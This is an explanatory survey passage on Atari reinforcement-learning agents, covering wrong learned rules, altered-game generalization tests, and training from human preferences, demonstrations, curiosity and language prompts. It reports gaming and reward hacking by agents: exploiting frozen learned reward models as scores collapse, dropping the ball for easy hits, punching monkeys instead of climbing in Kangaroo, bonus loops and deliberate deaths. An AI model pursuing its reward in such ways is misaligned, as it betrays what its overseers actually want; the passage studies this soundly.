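Suppose the opponent hits the ball at height 60 and it reaches the agent's side at height 150. In the normal game, the opponent's paddle would also have moved to about 150 by then, so an agent could follow either the paddle or the ball. In the altered game, the opponent's paddle stays at 60. An agent that follows that paddle is 90 pixels away from the ball, and its own paddle is only 16 pixels high. DQN's average score fell from 19 to −15, and PPO's from 18 to −15.

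### Why the normal score looks the same

A return depends on what an agent does, not on why it does it. Let rule A move the paddle to the height of the ball, and rule B move it to the height of the opponent's paddle. If A and B choose the same action in every situation that comes up, they produce the same games with the same probabilities, and their expected returns G are equal:

E[G under A] = E[G under B]

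In real Pong, the two rules differ slightly because the opponent lags behind the ball, but the paddle is tall enough that small errors rarely matter. Running more test games would not show which rule an agent uses, and neither would sticky actions, which delay the agent's moves but do not stop the opponent from following the ball. The reward does little to steer the learning algorithm toward A, just as the scores do little to show someone reading the results table which rule the agent learned.

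### ALE's own modes and difficulties

The idea of testing agents on altered games is older than the Pong discovery. Many Atari games came with several versions, which players chose with switches on the console. ALE offered only the default version until Machado and colleagues added the others. They call each combination of a game mode and a difficulty setting a flavour. In ALE, 48 games have more than one flavour, and together these games have 414 flavours. The games' designers made these versions too, not AI researchers.

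Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, trained DQN on the default flavour of four games for 50 million frames and tested it on nine other flavours. It did badly on most of them. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road and earns a point for each crossing, the average scores were as follows:

| Flavour of Freeway | DQN trained on the default | DQN trained on this flavour | Best single action, repeated |
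|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Default | 31.4 | 31.4 | 23.0 |
| Some cars change speed | 15.8 | 29.9 | 7.5 |
| More and faster vehicles, including buses | 0.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| The same, and a collision sends the chicken back to the start | 0.1 | 0.0 | 4.2 |

After 50 million frames of training, the agent did worse on the busier road than a policy that holds the joystick in one direction, so it had not learned the rule "go up and avoid the cars".

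Farebrother and colleagues also tested the agent every 500,000 frames during training. Its scores on the two busiest flavours rose at first and then fell, while its play on the default road kept improving. This is overfitting, in which a learner adapts to peculiarities of its training material and does worse on other material. Two standard countermeasures, switching off random parts of the network during training and penalizing large weights, raised the score on the first busy flavour from 0.2 to 5.8. But in a flavour of Breakout with invisible bricks, they lowered the score from 43.4 to 31.0.

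The network had still learned something useful. An agent trained with these countermeasures and then given another 50 million frames on the first busy flavour scored 25.4, compared with 7.5 for an agent that spent 100 million frames on that flavour alone.

Many of the flavours are harder than the default, which weakens these experiments as evidence that the agents learned the wrong rules. In Hero, a game about rescuing miners, the altered modes start at level 5 or later, while the agent trained on the default mode had only reached level 3 or 4. A person with the same experience would probably struggle too.

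### Making the games easier

Delfosse and colleagues designed their 2025 study to avoid this weakness. Their software, HackAtari, overwrites parts of the console's memory while a game is running. It can recolor, freeze or remove objects, and most of the changes make the game no harder. The team tested six types of agent that play from the screen, including DQN, PPO and IMPALA, on 32 altered versions of 17 games. Each agent had trained on the normal games with sticky actions for 200 million frames, and got no practice on the altered ones.

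The researchers also recruited people online and kept the results of 128 of them. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played an altered version for 15. These are some of the average scores, before and after the change:

| Game | Change | DQN | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pong | Opponent stands still while the ball approaches | 19 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
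| Freeway | All cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite | Ice floes stand still in a line | 5,431 → 198 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Boxing | The player's boxer turns red | 92 → −2 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Space Invaders | Shields move three pixels to the right | 4,173 → 475 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

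When every car in Freeway is parked, the player only has to walk across. People doubled their score in this version, but DQN never got across.

To compare games, Delfosse and colleagues measure each score S from the level R of random play in the same version:

change = ((S altered − R altered) − (S normal − R normal)) / |S normal − R normal|

Random play scores −20.6 in both versions of Pong, so DQN's margin over random play fell 86%, from 39.6 points in the original to 5.6 in the altered version. People's margin rose about 55%, from 5.4 to 8.4. IMPALA held up best of the six agents, but it still lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15 games that people also played. People improved in 13 of those 15 games, but did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the altered version adds police cars, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man.

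The percentages measure how well each player coped with the change, not which player scored higher. In Space Invaders, DQN lost about nine tenths of its lead over random play but still outscored the human players, 475 to 287.

The comparison also favors people in two ways. They always played the altered version last, when they had the most practice, and unlike the agents, they could keep learning during those 15 minutes. Only eight or nine people played each game, so the small gains in Boxing and Space Invaders may be due to practice or luck. The gains in Freeway and Frostbite are hard to explain that way. For practice to overturn the general result, it would have to have hidden a real increase in difficulty in most of the games.

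### Not every drop has the same cause

A change of color tests something different from a change in the opponent's behavior. In Breakout, DQN may have a good rule for moving the paddle to the ball but fail to detect the ball when it is red. Results from agents that received a map of the objects instead of the full picture support this explanation. When the paddle and ball turned red, the score of one such agent, trained with PPO, fell only from 259 to 256, while the score of a PPO agent that received the full picture fell from 391 to 4.

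*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a useful control for such tests. It recolors the bricks in one version of Breakout, and the score display and the wall above the bricks in another, so that about the same number of pixels change in both. If both versions lower an agent's performance equally, the agent is probably sensitive to unfamiliar images in general.

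The results also depend on exactly how the game is altered. In Freeway, MDQN, a variant of DQN, scored almost nothing when the cars stood still but 40 when they stopped at the edge. IMPALA scored 35 when the cars stood still and only 11 when they stopped at the edge. In Star Gunner, DQN, MDQN and IMPALA did much better than normal when the flying enemies stood still. IMPALA's score rose from 167,000 to 878,000, but PPO's fell from 29,000 to 4,000. Because a single altered version can make an agent look helpless or adaptable, testing on several versions of each game is better.

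### What JAXtari adds

HackAtari can change only what the console keeps in its working memory. JAXtari has no such limit because its developers rewrote the games, so a researcher can move the ladders in Kangaroo or swap the pictures of the objects with a few lines of code.

Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on 15 of JAXtari's 45 games, three times each for 10 million steps, and tested them without further training on altered versions. Scores fell in most cases and rarely improved. On several games, a simplification or new graphics alone made the agent fail, even though the game played as before. The result extends the 2025 findings to more kinds of change, though for only one learning algorithm. These agents also trained without sticky actions, so memorized play may explain some of the failures.

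JAXtari's greatest practical gain is speed. It runs at least a million steps per second on one graphics processor, compared with at most 360,000 for ALE's own parallel version on a large server. Training an agent from screen images for 100 million steps takes 32 minutes on average. This speed makes it easier to train a second agent on the altered game, as Farebrother and colleagues did, to check whether the game is still learnable.

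Being able to edit the games more freely also makes it easier to design a meaningless test. One version of Seaquest punishes the player for shooting enemies. If an agent keeps shooting in that version, this doesn't show that it learned a wrong rule, because nobody told it that the reward had changed. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that some changes alter the objective or the best policy, and recommend reporting results for the different kinds of change separately.

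### Is it fair to test an agent on a game it never saw?

One can object that the agents did everything they were trained to do. The opponent in normal Pong always follows the ball, so an agent that relies on this has learned a real regularity of the game. Learning algorithms are only expected to work well in situations like those they were trained on, and a game with a motionless opponent is not such a situation.

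The usual reply, that the changes make the game no harder for people, doesn't quite answer the objection. It shows that a player with a sensible understanding of the game can cope, but people know before they start that a parked car is harmless and that a ball is still a ball when it turns red. An agent has to learn this from the screen and the score, and the normal game may not contain the information.

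In Pong, however, an agent can earn the same reward with a rule that works in both the normal and the altered game. In 2024, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects that their agent received and trained it again on the normal game. It scored 17.5, compared with 17.2 before, and it could also play when the opponent was invisible. IMPALA kept most of its score against the motionless opponent even though it had learned from the full picture, with the opponent included.

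So the objection is a valid defense of the learning algorithm, since nothing in training favored one winning rule over another. But a high score still doesn't show which rule the agent learned. The altered game is irrelevant to a claim only that an agent averages 19 points in ALE's Pong, but it is a fair test of the claim that the agent has learned to track and return a ball, and DQN fails that test.

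### A wrong rule is not a score exploit

In Pong, the fault lay in the rule the agent learned, whereas a score exploit usually comes from a fault in the reward or in the game itself. The reward in Pong was adequate. The agent earned its points by getting the ball past the opponent, as the designers intended, and rewarding matches won instead of points would have left the two rules just as hard to tell apart. Delfosse and colleagues compare this with CoinRun, a platform game outside ALE in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, agents ran past it to the end.

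Kangaroo shows the opposite fault. The player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so agents tend to stay there and punch. An agent that understood the game better would still do this as long as the scoring stayed the same.

Some of the altered games mix the two faults. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the monkeys and coconuts from Kangaroo in 2025, DQN's score fell from 9,669 to 19, while the human score rose from 460 to 2,431. The researchers count this as a failure to adapt to an easier game, which it is, but the change also removed the targets the agent had learned to seek for reward. We therefore can't tell from the drop whether the agent would have climbed if climbing had earned more points.

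## Training without the score, or with more than the score

The agent that stays on Kangaroo's bottom floor punching monkeys is doing what the scoring rewards. To get it to climb, researchers would have to convey that aim in some other way. They have tried asking people which of two clips shows better play, recording human players for the agent to copy, rewarding curiosity, and giving instructions in words. Most of these experiments still use the game score to measure success. The score can show whether an agent trained without points has learned to earn them, but not whether it plays better in ways the score doesn't measure.

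### Asking people which clip is better

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on seven Atari games without giving them the score. While an agent played, the software picked pairs of 1.7-second clips from its games. A person said which clip was better, that the two were equally good, or that they couldn't be compared. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to assign rewards that agreed with these choices, and the agent trained on those rewards.

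If R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the predicted rewards in the two clips, the model's probability that the person prefers the first is

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

With R₁ = 2 and R₂ = 1, this probability is 73%. Training adjusts the rewards so that the choices people made become more probable. The model also includes a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which lowers the 73% to 71%.

The formula depends only on the difference between R₁ and R₂, so adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing, and the comparisons can't determine which rewards are above zero. In a game with ordinary episodes this would be a serious problem, because an agent would try to prolong the game if its rewards were all positive and to end it if they were all negative. Christiano and colleagues hid lost lives and the ends of episodes from the agent, mainly because these signals give away part of the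 task. Hiding them also solves this problem, because in one endless game the constant adds the same amount to every policy's return.

The score display could also reveal the task, so they covered it with a black rectangle. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, show why this is necessary. They trained reward models to predict the real points from the screen, with the display visible. The Seaquest model relied mostly on the display, because detecting a change in the digits was enough. The Breakout model relied on the ball, but only because that game updates its display one step too late for the prediction.

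Contractors made 5,500 comparisons per game, which took about five hours and would have cost $36 at the US minimum wage. Christiano and colleagues also ran the method with a simulated person who always prefers the clip with more points. Agents trained on the simulated comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the real points in Beam Rider and Pong, and eventually in Seaquest and Q\*bert. They improved in Space Invaders and Breakout but never matched the agents trained on the real points.

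Feedback from real people usually worked about as well as feedback from the simulated person, or slightly worse. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human feedback never learned to finish the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. In Enduro, a racing game, the agent trained on human feedback did better than A3C, a standard learning algorithm, did with the real points. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so it seldom discovers what earns points, but the contractors also rewarded it for getting closer. DQN gets similar results from the points alone, so the human feedback made the scored task easier to learn rather than teaching a different one.

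The contractors' instructions also stayed close to the scoring rules. For Q\*bert, contractors were told to favor changing the color of as many blocks as possible, and to treat jumping off the pyramid or running into enemies as very bad. A penalty for dying would probably discourage the deliberate deaths in Road Runner. But contractors were also told to ignore how the agent got into its situation and judge only what happened in the clip. They would probably have approved of the bonus loop in Bank Heist, because a 1.7-second clip shows the agent collecting a bonus but not that it has been doing so for ten minutes.

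### Adding demonstrations

A person can only compare clips of what the agent already does. If it never leaves the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, the clips all look much the same. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, therefore had the agent start by imitating an expert's recorded games. It then improved using up to 6,800 comparisons, while the recordings stayed in its memory. In some runs the software also generated comparisons that always ranked an expert's clip above one from the agent's early play.

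Most of the runs used simulated comparisons. The table shows their results with the extra comparisons, alongside those of Hester and colleagues, who used the same recordings either for imitation alone or together with the game's points:

| Game | Expert's average | Imitation alone | Recordings and comparisons | Recordings and points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Beam Rider | 16,204 | 366 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
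| Breakout | 38 | 3.5 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 135 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 5,903 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 576 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | −20 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 43,048 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,134 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 196 | 500 | 12,400 |

In Pong and Private Eye, agents trained on the simulated person's comparisons did better than agents trained on the points. The simulated person knew only the points, so this advantage can't come from human judgement. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a learned reward can be easier to learn from because it gives credit to behavior that usually comes just before a gain. The extra comparisons also helped in Private Eye. Without recordings, the agent made no progress in Private Eye or Montezuma's Revenge.

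Seaquest had the worst result because the agent never learned to come up for air. The simulated person penalized the end of a game, but the extra shooting time from staying underwater outweighed the penalty. Comparisons also carry little information about the size of a reward, much like clipped rewards. A person who prefers 100 points to 10 gives the same answer as one who prefers 11 to 10, so the learned reward for bringing a full load of divers to the surface was too low.

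When Ibarz and colleagues had real people make the comparisons instead of simulating them, the agent did better only in Beam Rider and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. People got 5% to 10% of their answers wrong, which was enough to hurt the agent in Montezuma's Revenge but not in most other games.

### Exploiting a learned reward

A reward model is only an estimate of what people want, so an agent may find behavior that the model overrates, a problem called reward hacking. To test for it, Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them, and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed. The models had learned only roughly when a reward was due, and the agents exploited the imprecision.

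During normal training, people see clips of the agent's latest behavior. Once an exploit becomes common, it appears in the clips, people mark it as bad, and the reward model changes. Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops in score during this process but report persistent reward hacking only when the feedback was frozen. Christiano and colleagues had found a similar problem in Pong. When their agent got all its comparisons at the start of training, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and the same rally repeated forever.

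The paper's appendix reports exceptions to this finding. In Pong and Breakout, the raters giving live feedback cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. Their agents sometimes learned to drop the ball, because the restart gave them an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, raters tried to discourage deaths, and the agent learned to do almost nothing. Continued feedback can correct a model that mispredicts the raters' judgements, but it did not fix these problems, probably because the judgements themselves, made clip by clip, rewarded behaviour the raters didn't want.

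Ibarz and colleagues recognized the exploits by comparing the predicted reward with the game score. In a task without a score, someone would have to notice such exploits by watching the agent.

### Copying a human player

Imitation comes closest to making human play the goal. Hester and colleagues recorded a person playing 42 games, for 6 to 84 minutes each, and trained a network to predict the person's action from the screen. The network trained without the score and without playing the games, and it scored worse than the person in every one. In Ms. Pac-Man it averaged 692 points, while the person's lowest score was 31,781.

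In most games the network couldn't reproduce all of the person's choices, even on the recorded screens. Hester and colleagues suggest that people may use information that isn't available to the agent, which sees only the last four frames. Small errors probably also accumulate. A recording covers only one path through the game, so one wrong move can take the agent to a screen it has no example for.

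Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations (DQfD) learns from the game's points, on a logarithmic scale, as well as from human play, so it does not test demonstrations alone. It beat the human demonstrator's best score in 14 of the 42 games and outscored pure imitation in all but Pitfall, Private Eye and Solaris.

These scores can't show which agent played more like the person. An imitator that chose the right route through a maze but mistimed its jumps could score as badly as one that learned nothing. Hester and colleagues left it to future work to measure how human and agent play differ.

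### Curiosity without a score

An agent can also learn with no human guidance at all. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, rewarded agents for finding things they could not predict. One network, φ, turns each screen x into a short list of numbers. Another, f, tries to predict the list for the next screen from the current screen and the chosen action a. The reward is the squared error:

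r = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

where x′ is the next screen. As f improves, familiar parts of the game bring less reward, and the agent has to look elsewhere.

Burda and colleagues gave their agents no points and no signal when a game ended. They removed the end-of-game signal because it can reveal much of the task. In Breakout, for example, a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays alive is enough to produce a high score.

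Curiosity-driven agents outscored random play in 70% of 48 Atari games when they used features from a fixed random network, and in 75% when they used features learned to represent what the agent's actions affect. In some games, they scored comparably to agents trained on points.

Breakout shows why a curious agent can earn points without being trained on the score. Breaking a brick earns points and also leaves a less familiar pattern of bricks. Losing the last life brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times, so it tries to keep the ball in play.

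Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers guide players by showing them new things as they progress, so novelty and points tend to go together. They didn't test this explanation, but it is plausible because people had to enjoy these games. It also supports using the score, since points in many games seem to accompany progress through what the designers built. The evidence is modest, though, because random play is easy to beat, and in some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agents did not beat it. Their low scores don't show whether they explored badly or found something more interesting than scoring.

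An agent rewarded for seeking unpredictable things may get stuck watching something random, such as a television showing static. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes a version of this in Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent trained on both curiosity and the game's points kept moving back and forth between two rooms. Sticky actions, which add randomness to defeat memorized play, made it impossible to predict whether the next step would take the agent through the doorway, so it kept collecting curiosity reward there.

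Random network distillation avoids this by having the agent predict something that involves no chance. A fixed random network computes numbers from the current screen, and a second network learns to match them. The error is large on unfamiliar screens and shrinks with practice. Without any points, one agent found 21 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. Four of the five runs with that setting reached a best return of 6,700, compared with 4,753 for the average human. The agents didn't keep scoring that well, because an object they had collected many times was no longer novel.

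An agent trained on both this curiosity and the points averaged 8,152, against 2,497 for one trained on the points alone. Once it had collected every reward it could reliably get, it often started taking risks, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull. It also rarely finished the level, which has four keys for six doors. The last room lies behind two of those doors, so a player has to save two keys. Opening an easier door earns points immediately, and curiosity didn't give the agent a strong enough reason to wait.

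### Instructions in words

People usually learn what a game is about from a manual, and vision-language models can now read one too. *Atari-GPT* (2024) concluded that such models could not yet control Atari games without specific training. *AtariBench* tests newer models on 20 games. Each prompt explains the objective and what the actions do, then shows recent play and the current screen. The game pauses while the model writes a short thought and chooses up to ten actions.

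Success is measured by the reward ALE reports over a fixed 30 seconds, averaged over ten runs with sticky actions off. If the game ends early, it restarts. The prompts also tell the model whenever it gains or loses points or loses a life, so their text supplements the score rather than replacing it. Removing these messages lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's average in Breakout from 2.3 points to 1.5, because the model sometimes failed to serve a new ball. For the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, the messages made no detectable difference in any of the four games tested.

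Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had the best average ranks among the models, and random play was consistently near the bottom. Conventional agents trained on a single game were available for 16 of the games and came first in 14 of them.

Misunderstanding the aim was rarely the reason the models did badly. Another model, GPT-5.6-Sol, examined 300 decisions by three of the models and found 106 failures:

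| Main cause | Failures |
|---|---:|
| Misjudging motion or where something was heading | 41 |
| Choosing or carrying out the wrong action | 27 |
| Misjudging where things were relative to each other | 19 |
| Failing to see or recognize an object | 15 |
| Poor exploration | 3 |
| Misunderstanding the task or rules | 1 |

This is almost the reverse of the agent in Kangaroo, which controls its character well but has no information that it is supposed to rescue anyone. The judge can also make mistakes, but it correctly answered 93% of a separate set of questions about the games, compared with 86% for the best model under test.

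One small experiment in Phoenix changed the goal by telling two models in the prompt that avoiding bombs was the top priority. Among 100 sampled thoughts from each model, those focused on survival rose from 19 to 25 for Gemini 2.5 Flash but fell from 34 to 16 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models' average scores rose slightly. *AtariBench* treats this sensitivity to wording as a nuisance and uses the fixed 30 seconds partly to reduce it. That is sensible for comparing how well models see and react, but it doesn't show whether a model would follow an instruction that lowered its score.

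### Measuring something other than points

A few experiments use a measure other than the score. In Montezuma's Revenge, the number of rooms an agent finds shows how far it explored, regardless of how many points it collected. In the curiosity study, Burda and colleagues also had one agent control both paddles in Pong. Every point won was also a point lost, so they measured the length of the games instead of the score. The rallies grew longer until the emulator broke down, cycling through background colors and ignoring the controls. Outside ALE, *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can complete ten popular video games, which is closer to what most players mean by beating a game.

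The clearest exception in ALE is a second Enduro experiment by Christiano and colleagues. They wanted the car to stay level with the other cars, which the game's points do not reward. After training on about 1,300 comparisons that the researchers made themselves, the agent stayed almost exactly even with other cars for a substantial part of each game, though changes in the background disrupted this behavior.

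This shows that comparisons can teach an agent something the score leaves out, but the only evidence is the researchers' own description and videos. A firmer test would be to show other people recordings of whole games by agents trained on points and agents trained on comparisons, without saying which is which, and ask them which agent played better. Whole games would show the repeated loops and deliberate deaths that short clips hide.
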